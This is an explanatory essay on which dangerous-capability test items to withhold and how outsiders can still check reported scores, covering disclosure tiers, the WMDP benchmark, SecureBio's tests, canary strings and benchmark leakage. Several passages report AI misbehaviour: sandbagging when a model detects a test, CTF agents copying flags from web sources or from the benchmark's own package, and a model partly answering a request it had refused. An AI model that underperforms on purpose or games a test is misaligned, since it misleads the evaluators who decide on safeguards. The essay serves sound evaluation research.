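# Withholding dangerous-capability test items: what to keep private and what outsiders can still verify

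## What dangerous-capability tests are and why their items are kept private

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests on new models. The scores appear in a model report, also called a system card, which the company publishes alongside the model, but many of the questions are left out.

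A reader may therefore learn that a model scored 52% on a test of laboratory skill but have no way to see the questions. The secrecy has good reasons, but it means regulators and outside researchers have to take the score on trust. The practical problem is how much of a test its owner can hide while still leaving outsiders something to check.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that dangerous-capability tests are widely used to trigger conditional safety plans, in which a company promises extra safeguards if a model turns out to have a given ability.

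### The parts of a test

A test starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and which step an AI model would make easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example. A small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous pathogen, and its main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill. The evaluator therefore tests whether the AI model gives expert-level advice when an experiment goes wrong.

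The items are the individual questions or tasks. Here is a harmless invented one with the same shape as a laboratory troubleshooting question:

> A baker stirs dried yeast into water at 75 °C, mixes the dough and leaves it for two hours. It does not rise. The same flour and packet of yeast worked last week. What went wrong, and what should the baker change?
>
> Under the scoring rule, an answer earns one point for stating that the hot water killed the yeast and one for giving a water temperature between 30 and 45 °C. The item counts as solved only with both points.

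A multiple-choice item can be graded with just an answer key, but an open answer like this one needs a rubric and a grader to apply it. One biology test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) used a language model as the grader, with detailed rubrics.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. It matters because a half-hearted attempt produces a low score that makes the model look safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model tested with its safeguards on may also look less dangerous than it would after release, once somebody finds a way around those safeguards.

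A human baseline makes a model's score easier to interpret. For another test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 12 experts with PhDs answered 52 troubleshooting questions, and the researchers took the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as the level that would signal concern. Models can exceed such a baseline. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model beat the human-expert reference on a test of practical knowledge about pathogens of biosecurity concern, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. The comparison is loose because the experts had answered only subsets of the questions, but a test on which every model reaches expert level is not much use for showing that any of them is safe.

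The last component is the threshold, which connects the score to a decision. In the worked example by McCaslin and colleagues, human novices score 60%. A score below that is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, so 60% is a rule-out threshold. A score of 60% or higher is only some evidence that the model has the capability, and the evaluator has to test further. This is because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that does poorly on the questions will almost certainly fail at the laboratory work, but doing well on them doesn't show that it would succeed.

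### Three reasons to withhold items

If the baking question were instead about growing a pathogen, and about the step where amateurs usually fail, the question would reveal which step matters and the answer key would explain how to get past it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Even without the key, the question could point an ill-intentioned reader to a promising method, which is an attention hazard.

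In this case, the dangerous content needs to be hidden, but the rest of the item can often be shown. McCaslin and colleagues show a redacted item that blacks out the pathogen, the trait and hundreds of words of protocol. The reader can still see what kind of task it is, what laboratory it assumes and how hard it is compared with the other items. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, similarly publishes sanitized items with their identifiers and labels so that outsiders can reproduce the statistics. There can therefore be levels of disclosure between publishing the full text and publishing nothing.

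Another option is to write items that are not hazardous themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that covers harmless biology related to biological threats. Such items test dangerous capability less directly. The virology test in *Beam Model Technical Report* also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the report treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

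Contamination is a separate problem that also affects harmless items. It occurs when test items or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. This can happen by accident if someone posts a question online, a crawler collects it, and the next model trains on it. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that fairly small leaks, verbatim or rephrased, can inflate scores. The exact wording and the answers therefore need protection, but people can know the subject, for example that the test covers yeast. In the biology study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), human participants had to agree not to share the questions.

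Such an agreement does not cover the model's owner. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that an evaluator who queries a model over the internet must send the whole question to the company that runs the model, and the company can log the question. Canary strings are unique markers that help developers filter test files out of training data, but they work only if developers look for them.

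Gaming means deliberately shaping a model or a test run to get a desired score without the matching change in capability. On an ordinary leaderboard, developers want a high score. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the strongest. On a dangerous-capability test, a company may prefer a low score to avoid safeguards and delay.

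The scoring rule helps such a company most. A developer who knew that the baking item requires both points could train its model to name the cause and leave out the temperature. The item would then count as unsolved, even though any user could get the temperature by asking one more question.

### Errors in both directions

Scores on these tests can thus be too high or too low. A score that is too high leads the company to restrict or delay a model that lacks the capability, while one that is too low leads it to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

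Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, measured score inflation in hacking tests. In a capture-the-flag contest, players prove they have solved a security puzzle by submitting the secret string, or flag, hidden behind it. Researchers like to reuse old contests to test AI agents, but the solutions are often online. Lee and colleagues ran agents on 180 old challenges and on five contests still in progress. The success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the live ones.

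That gap proves little by itself, since the live contests may have been harder. In a better comparison, the agent got the same challenges but was told not to use prior knowledge of the specific challenge. It solved 35 of 360, down from 49 (a fall from 13.6% to 9.7%), though the instruction may also have made it more cautious, so memory may not explain the whole drop. The plainest evidence came from web search, which raised one agent's success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts at cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. Once it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from that. Real attackers can search the web too, but they won't find a posted solution for a network that nobody has broken into.

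The experiment tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models, so the percentages are dated, though the mechanism may still apply. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) highlights another limit, which is that figures like these describe whole sets of attempts and cannot show which individual solutions were genuine.

Test scores can also be inflated by flaws in the questions rather than by leaks, and keeping the questions private would not fix those flaws. For example, *Deep Ignorance* dropped every WMDP-Bio question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868 questions.

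Deflation is harder to notice, because a developer has little reason to question a reassuring result. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop answering the test items that the developer knows about. Training that aims to remove the underlying knowledge is called unlearning. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge. They chose 25 facts about a harmless subject, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and trained a small model to forget the answers to direct questions about them, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.

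Before training with RMU, a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, the model correctly answered direct questions about 92% of the facts. Afterward, it did so for only 4%. The researchers then added indirect questions, which asked about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. The model answered at least one phrasing correctly for 80% of the facts. Adding reversed questions, which supply the fact and ask for the event, raised the figure to 100%. Reversed questions are easier to guess, so 80% is probably the fairer number.

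Three of the six methods did much better, leaving the model with at most 16% of the facts under every phrasing. An evaluator with only the direct questions would have had trouble telling these three apart from RMU, since the best methods scored 0% on those questions and RMU scored 4%.

That experiment used a toy subject and a small model, so it is some way from a weapons test. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because one of its three datasets concerns biological weapons. It applied standard measures of forgetting both to the text a model was supposed to forget and to closely related text. The two results disagreed in 61.1% of the scenarios, and in most of those the model had forgotten the related text less well. Both experiments show that training a model against a real dangerous-capability test could work and that fresh phrasings would help to expose it,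 but neither is evidence that any company has done this.

A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that described penalties for high scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation. They then gave the models ordinary data-analysis questions with a note presenting them as part of such an evaluation. The models sandbagged on 43% of questions before the training and 96% after it. Because the researchers deliberately built in the incentive, the 96% is not an estimate of how ordinary models behave. But the note triggered the sandbagging, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented it. Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In a blind exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the testers at first classified only one model in five correctly.

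### Content and design

If different risks call for hiding different things, a test's owner can publish some parts of the test and withhold others. Truong and colleagues argue for keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys and the method of adding up the results. The design is the account of what the test is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does so.

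The case for private content draws partly on economics. If a developer does not know which of two sets of scoring weights will determine its reward, it has to spread its effort over everything that might count. That result depends on particular assumptions, such as that the developer is averse to risk. The same literature also contains results that count against secrecy. Developers can pool their scores to work out what a fixed hidden test contains, and hiding the scoring rule can make the results less accurate, particularly when the test's owner misjudges what developers believe about it. The case for public design is simpler. A test with "general intelligence" in its title might mostly measure coding, and outsiders could not tell without seeing the design.

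Two existing testing programs offer precedents for keeping test items private while publishing other information about the tests. The College Board keeps live questions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, confidential, but it publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that vendors don't see beforehand and often don't see afterwards, but it publishes its protocols and detailed results.

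Both comparisons make dangerous-capability tests look somewhat more trustworthy than they are. The College Board can check SAT scores against students' later grades, but nobody can check a bioweapons score against a record of attacks. NIST is credible because it doesn't sell face-recognition software, while AI companies often test their own models.

It is also unclear whether scoring rules should be public or private. Truong and colleagues put the rules for matching and adding up answers in the private content, but elsewhere count scoring criteria as part of the public design. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they fixed those ranges before running the test. For dangerous capabilities, it seems sensible to treat these two kinds of rule differently. The point scheme for each item can stay private, since a developer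 could use it to fail deliberately. The threshold should be public, even though a developer could aim just below it, because readers cannot interpret the score without it.

Some people reject any such compromise and want benchmarks to be either wholly private or fully open. The announcement of a 2026 discussion session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, made the case for wholly private benchmarks that their owners continually refresh, because a model cannot train on tests that are never released. This deals with contamination but leaves outsiders with nothing to examine. According to Truong and colleagues, advocates of full openness reply that hiding any part of a test invites bias and favours insiders, and that the answer to contamination is to keep writing new public tests. This is a serious position for mathematics or coding, but it fails for the most hazardous biology items because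 each new public test would be a new information hazard.

### A suite of 200 items

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has a suite of 200 laboratory-troubleshooting items, with a rule-out threshold of 60%. Of these items, 120 are too hazardous to publish. The evaluator randomly selects 40 of the 80 publishable items as a held-out set, to compare with the published items, and publishes the other 40.

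Suppose a model can solve 65% of the items in every part of the suite, which puts it above the threshold. That is 130 items, 26 of them published. If its developer trains it to fail all 40 published items, it solves 104, or 52%, and the evaluator wrongly rules out the capability. Now suppose a weaker model can solve 50% of the items in every part, or 100 items, 20 of them published. If it has memorized all 40 published answers, it solves 120, or 60%, and sets off a false alarm. In both cases, the model's score on the 160 unpublished items would give its true rate, but the outsider cannot see those items.

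## Deciding which items and details to withhold

In the hypothetical suite of 200 items, 120 are too hazardous to publish. An evaluator could arrive at that number by asking four questions about each item:

1. What does the question reveal to someone who can't answer it?
2. What does the answer reveal?
3. What does the item reveal to someone who also reads the other published items?
4. What would a high score tell an attacker?

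The question and the answer need separate checks because either can be hazardous. A question that hints at which step matters could help an amateur more than the answer, which he might find in a textbook once he knew what to look up. In other items, the question is ordinary and only the answer contains a trick that people normally learn in the laboratory.

When only the answer is hazardous, the evaluator might publish the question alone. This works less well as models improve. If a released model can solve the item and its safeguards don't block the request, anyone can paste in the question and get the answer.

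Items that are harmless individually can also be hazardous together. For example, twenty questions about different ways a loaf can fail would together serve as a decent baking manual. The evaluator should therefore check for hazardous combinations last, among the items that passed the other checks, and check again before each new release.

The 200 items might divide like this:

| Items | What the evaluator found | What the public can still see |
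|---|---|---|
| 70 | The question points to a step that few amateurs know about | The kind of task, and a redacted example |
| 40 | The question is ordinary, but the answer explains how to get past a failure | The general subject and the kind of task |
| 10 | Each item is harmless, but together with the other publishable items they would cover a whole procedure | The number of items and the reason for withholding them |
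| 80 | No hazard | Everything, apart from the 40 items in the held-out set |

The question about high scores doesn't rule out any items here, but it affects how much detail the evaluator should report. Suppose the suite covers five stages of a procedure, with 40 items each, and a model solves 38, 36, 30, 18 and 8 of them. An attacker who sees only the total, 130 of 200 or 65%, learns just that the model is broadly capable. With the separate scores, he could also work out where to rely on the model and where to look for human help. Those scores matter to a regulator too, because the model's weakness at the last stage might be what keeps it from being dangerous. The evaluator can publish the total and give the regulator the breakdown.

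When reviewers disagree about an item, it makes sense to withhold it even if only one of them objects, because the evaluator can release it later but can't take back a published item. However, this rule also withholds more harmless items. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of the harmless items, and their mistakes are independent, the evaluator withholds about 14% of the harmless items.

The reviewers don't have to work for the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, is co-funding a study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the findings to determine whether and when they are published. A set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats was also waiting for an information-hazard review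 before release.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The same decision applies to the rest of an evaluation, including its threat model, methods and results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out a preliminary scheme for biological tests, based on discussions among experts and member companies. Some information is made public, and more is shared with trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other AI developers. The most sensitive information stays with the parties responsible for guarding against a model's risks, such as its developer or, where appropriate, a government agency.

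| Tier | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; task examples\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis of results\*; model enhancements\* |
| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

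An asterisk means that the tier may change with the results. For instance, a developer might keep a vulnerability private until it has been fixed, or until a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The Forum's guidance on naming a vulnerable model is less clear. In one passage it favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but in another it advises against publishing the name of a model with a seriously exploitable weakness.

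Hidden test items count as a private dataset, so under the Forum's minimum the public would get the overall score, the human baseline and one example question with hazardous details, such as a virus's name, blacked out. The hypothetical evaluator who publishes 40 full items therefore discloses much more than that minimum.

Experts disagreed most clearly about "model enhancements", which are elicitation methods such as fine-tuning. Many wanted these to be public, but the Forum did not find enough agreement and put them in the middle tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators could still publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent. This would help readers who see a low score judge how hard the evaluator tried.

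The tiers deal with information hazards but do little about gaming. The Forum lists model developers among the parties who may receive private datasets. That is reasonable if the concern is terrorists, but a developer who might train its model to fail the test should not have the answer key. Under its published principles, SecureBio, an independent organization that tests AI models for biological risks, withholds the solutions and scoring information when it runs a private test for a developer. It also reports only summary statistics so that the developer can't work out which tasks to target.

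### When disclosure depends on the result

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency in every category when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. They argue that details of such a test are less likely to help anyone cause harm, and that outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level facts, such as the overall risk level.

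There is a good case for treating the two claims differently, because a company may prefer a low score. A company that says its model is dangerous usually takes on extra costs, though the claim may also be good advertising.

But a model's failure on a test makes only some details less hazardous. If a model can't do the task, publishing its answers or the elicitation methods probably won't help an attacker much. The items themselves are just as hazardous as before, because a person can read them or give them to a better model. A claim of inability is therefore a reason to publish more about the test's methods and results, but not any of the 120 hazardous items.

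The practice can also suggest to readers that a model is dangerous, even if they see only how much its developer published. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 tested models cross a threshold and that developers write thin reports about 18 of them. Developers also write thin reports about 20 of the 80 safer models, to protect trade secrets or to hide a weak test. A model with a thin report then has a 47% chance of having crossed the threshold (18 of 38), compared with 3% for a model with a full report (2 of 62).

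A thin report may mean that the model is dangerous or just that the company is secretive, and readers can't tell which. An attacker can also infer that the model may be dangerous, so cutting details partly reveals what the cuts were supposed to hide. If the company states the risk level, as the Forum suggests, readers no longer have to guess the result, but they still can't check it. A company could avoid much of this by deciding, before it runs the test, which details of the test's design to publish, and then publishing them whatever the score.

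### Public proxies, restricted items and classified tests

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid hazardous items altogether in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They thought companies' private tests were holding back research on reducing the risks, so they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that anyone could use. The questions are proxies that cover knowledge leading up to, resembling or forming one component of hazardous knowledge. For example, a question might cover one part of a cyberweapon without explaining how to build the whole weapon.

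The researchers asked experts to flag any question that seemed sensitive and immediately dropped any that were flagged. Two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, the subjects that caused the most concern. The team also assessed the question set against US export controls with help from outside lawyers. The researchers limited what they included on some whole subjects, such as releasing pandemic agents, and noted that a public benchmark can't even list every area of biology with dangerous uses.

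The researchers removed 122 sensitive biology questions, leaving 1,520 public ones, and used the private set to check whether the public questions were a fair substitute. Two models scored similarly on both sets, before and after unlearning. Unlearning cut one model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%.

This was a clever use of the withheld questions because it gave outsiders evidence about the sensitive material without showing it to them. But the evidence is limited. Both models were small by current standards, and the same project produced both sets of questions. Agreement between two multiple-choice tests also doesn't show that either one measures practical ability, and researchers later found shortcuts in some WMDP items.

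The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio introduced in 2025, is closer to practical work. Test-takers must work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next, often with a photograph. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions. SecureBio also excluded a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

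The public can read how SecureBio made the test, what subjects it covers and how people and models scored. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their expertise, while a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the whole test in SecureBio's April 2026 assessment. Fewer people can read the questions. The Frontier Model Forum, which supported the project, announced that the dataset was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety.

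The Forum's announcement doesn't give a reason for this restriction. SecureBio describes the methods in the test as standard ones that researchers use every day for beneficial work, but the questions could be hazardous as a set because they bring together the problems that virologists think people are most likely to get wrong without expert guidance. The restriction's main purpose might instead be to prevent contamination. The reason affects how SecureBio could share, say, ten of the questions with an outsider. If the concern is the set as a whole, ten questions may be safe to publish. If the concern is contamination, SecureBio could show them to the outsider under a confidentiality agreement but shouldn't post them online.

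SecureBio has a more sensitive test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. SecureBio calls this test "non-public" but is not its only user. *Beam Model Technical Report*, by the AI company Reflection, includes results from the test's 100 questions and from a newer VCT of 279 questions.

Even for this test, SecureBio publishes scores and refusal rates by model. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. An attacker could use such figures to choose a model, which is the concern behind the question about high scores. The risk is smaller than it looks, because the developer had switched off a biological content filter for the assessment, so the refusal rate doesn't show what an ordinary user would encounter. The figures are also some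 of the most useful in the report for regulators and other developers, and publishing them seems right to me only because that usefulness outweighs the risk.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the law may prevent disclosure. The US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA specialists tried to get the model to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

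In its account, Anthropic confirms that the NNSA tested its models in a secure environment and had to keep certain information classified. Anthropic doesn't say there whether the test questions were classified or whether its own staff saw them. It also leaves out the questions and the results, so readers can't tell how well Claude did.

The account gives much more detail about a safeguard that came out of the tests. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations, and announced it in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. To test the classifier without exposing classified information or users'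 conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA checked the results.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, since the only errors were the 5.2% of worrying prompts that the classifier missed, and errors made up 3.8% of all prompts. But Anthropic acknowledges that nuclear conversations are rare in real use, and that the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations about events in the Middle East. The published numbers allow some scrutiny of the classifier, but they don't measure what Claude itself could do.

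Export law can restrict disclosure even when nothing is classified. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it might take US government permission to discuss with foreign nationals how a model could help weaponize a pathogen. The rules exempt some publicly available information, but confidential test results usually don't qualify. An evaluator who wants a foreign expert to inspect hidden items may therefore need legal advice first, even if the expert is trustworthy.

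### Hazard as an excuse

One objection to withholding test material is that a company can call it hazardous when it really wants to protect a trade secret or hide a bad test. Outsiders can't easily prove the company wrong because they can't see the material.

Companies mix security and commercial reasons for withholding details. The Frontier Model Forum lists proprietary concerns alongside misuse as grounds for keeping training data private, and it allows evaluators to restrict methods that are too sensitive or proprietary. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states in its opening notice that the full internal version has more detail on sensitive content, such as company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. All three are legitimate reasons to leave something out, but when a notice groups them together, readers can't tell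 which one explains a particular omission.

Secrecy can also make weak tests hard to spot. Epoch AI, a research organization, argues that benchmarks are the only biological risk tests now in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, partly because benchmarks usually come with example questions. It finds too little information about the other tests to work out what their reported performance means.

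The best reply to the suspicion that the hazard is just an excuse is that people with no AI model to sell withhold items too. Li and colleagues wanted a public benchmark and criticized private ones, yet they still held back 122 questions. SecureBio excluded some material from the VCT although it doesn't develop the models it tests. SecureBio isn't completely disinterested, since some companies pay for its assessments and a leaked test would be less useful to it, but these examples still make the suspicion hard to believe.

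I think the reply justifies withholding hazardous items, but not most of a test's design. The number of items, how the evaluator graded them, the experts' average score and the hours spent on elicitation rarely help anyone build a weapon. If a company also withholds these details and cites only hazard, readers have good reason to suspect another motive.

It is therefore a good sign when an evaluator states its reason for withholding each class of material. The evaluator with 200 items could publish the numbers in the table above and explain separately that it held out 40 harmless items to detect contamination and gaming. Outsiders would then know that they could safely inspect those 40 under a confidentiality agreement. If the evaluator also kept a grading program private for commercial reasons, it should say so instead of counting the program as a hazard.

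It also helps if the evaluator has a rule for what counts as hazardous. SecureBio withholds material if it appears among the BioTIER prompts that SecureBio recommends models refuse, or if consultation with academics, civil society and governments identifies it as hazardous. It treats intellectual property as a separate reason to withhold material. The rule leaves room for judgment, and SecureBio developed BioTIER itself, but an outsider can at least ask which part of the rule applied.

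Redactions should be narrow enough to leave the finding intact. In its GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio quotes a response in which the model refused a request but then named suitable protein-design tools. SecureBio replaces the purpose and the tool names with short descriptions in square brackets, so readers can see that the model partly fulfilled the request after refusing it, but they can't use the answer.

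That finding was unwelcome for OpenAI, the model's developer, so its publication is reassuring. Under SecureBio's rules, developers may identify confidential business information for redaction but can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also commits to saying whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. Readers have to trust that statement unless another party inspects the full material and signs an attestation, which a later section covers.

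None of these signs guarantees that a test is good, since a company could explain every redaction carefully and still have written poor questions. But if it also publishes its grading method, human baseline and elicitation effort, outsiders have a fair chance of noticing some of the weaknesses without reading any hazardous items.

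## Marking and protecting items that are published

The hypothetical evaluator can make contamination from the 40 items it publishes less likely by marking the files, encrypting them, restricting who can download them or setting licence terms. None of these measures makes a hazardous item safe to publish, so the 120 hazardous items stay private.

### How canary strings work

A canary string is a long random string of characters that works in three steps:

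1. The test's owner puts the string in every file.
2. Developers search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it.
3. Once a model is available, anyone can give it the beginning of the string and ask for the rest.

The last step works because a model could not plausibly guess the rest of the string. If the string has 32 hexadecimal digits and the tester supplies 16 of them, there are 16^16, or about 18 quintillion, ways to complete it. A model that gets it right must have seen the string. The tester should switch off web search first so that the model can't look the string up.

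The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, the BIG-bench string was meant to go into both the tasks and discussions of the benchmark. Owners of later benchmarks often built their own strings around the original, so that a developer who filtered for the BIG-bench string would catch their files too.

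Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it filters for the BIG-bench canary string and for another from the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organization. Its example of a marked test is Terminal-Bench, which measures ordinary command-line work rather than a dangerous capability. An outsider may have to open the published files to find out whether a particular dangerous-capability suite carries a canary. The owner could make this unnecessary by naming the string in the report and saying which files contain it.

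The hypothetical evaluator would benefit from putting two canary strings in each file. The BIG-bench string would trigger the filters that developers already run. The second string would be new, with a different one for the published items, the held-out items and the hazardous items, so that if a model ever reproduced it, the evaluator could tell which files had leaked.

Canary strings belong in the files but not in the prompts, where they could tip off a model that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. In *Propensities Please*, a note presenting questions as part of such an evaluation was enough to make specially trained models sandbag.

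### Models that reproduce the BIG-bench string

jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog note, quotes a report that two models could reproduce the BIG-bench string. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as a chat assistant. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, along with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which Google and Anthropic released in November 2025. The string has therefore turned up in models from three leading developers, more than three years after BIG-bench introduced it.

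If a model can complete the string, its developer probably trained it on text that contained the string. That text may not have included any test items, because people also put the string in blog posts about evaluations. The result also doesn't identify a particular test, because many benchmarks share the string.

The evidence that the items themselves leaked is better for GPT-4. In the report quoted by jmason.ie, GPT-4-base could recall large portions of the program code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks covered. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) add in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that OpenAI found BIG-bench too compromised to use.

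Even if a developer trained on the items, the scores may not have risen much. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put each benchmark question into the training data four times and found that the effect on scores shrank as training went on.

However, a leaked item may make up a larger share of a model's training data than its rarity on the web suggests. Developers often use a program to select the best-written pages for training, and these programs can rate test questions highly. In *Gaperon* (2025), researchers hid 35 benchmark documents among 99,965 ordinary ones and ran four of these programs on the mixture. One rated the benchmark documents so highly that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make a leaked item about 20 times as common in the training data, because the program would keep the item while discarding 95% of everything else. The researchers' own program did not have this effect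 to any significant degree.

A model's failure to complete the string is weak evidence that it didn't train on the items. The model may have seen the string too few times to memorize it, or its developer may have trained it not to recite such strings. A developer could also delete the string and keep the rest of the document. If an honest developer drops every marked document but does nothing else, its model won't know the string but may still have trained on many unmarked copies of the items.

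### Catching a model reciting the test

A more direct check is whether a model can recite the items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this with 20 public benchmarks and four base models, which haven't yet had their final training as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item that wasn't in the prompt as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

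Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the originals. It recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a graduate-level science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% of HumanEval and nothing from the other two.

These figures are probably too low, because the researchers ignored paraphrases and a model may have memorized items it doesn't recite. They are still much better evidence than a canary string, since they show which items leaked and how many.

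The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, but it gives a useful lower estimate.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic mentions as carrying a canary. Terminal-Bench's graders check some rules that the task instructions leave out. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated such hidden rules in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the original rule.

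A repeat of the audit on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An automatic judge did the counting, so a few of these may be lucky guesses. One example is hard to explain as luck. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for a task to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, it gave the exact ranges for all four voices that the hidden test checked.

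If the newer version of Terminal-Bench also contains the canary, outsiders can't tell whether the developer didn't filter for it or the rules reached the model through an unmarked copy.

### Filtering on the marker or on the text

Developers can also search their training data for the text of the items. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic filters for canary strings and also removes any document that contains at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer items, it breaks the text into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removes documents that share more than 40% of these sequences with a test.

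Small changes can defeat both methods. A web page with only four of the questions would pass the exact-match filter. A 40-word item, about the length of the baking question, contains 21 overlapping 20-word sequences. If someone changes the 20th word, 20 of those sequences no longer match, which leaves an overlap of about 5%. A translation would leave almost no overlap.

Anthropic found that rephrased questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, stayed in its training data despite its filters, as did official solutions and answers written by other models. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, and then wrote 237. That was the correct answer, but it didn't follow from the model's working. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization and asked people who write or use public tests to attach canary strings.

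Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME and warns that contamination may have inflated it.

Google apparently relies on the text alone to filter out benchmark data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, confirmed that the company chooses not to filter for canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. A commenter on the post who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this approach is stronger because it catches test questions whether or not a marker is present, but would have preferred to do both. These are forum comments, not an official account, so they don't show how well Google's filter works. The choice not to filter for canary strings would explain why Gemini 3 Pro knows the BIG-bench string.

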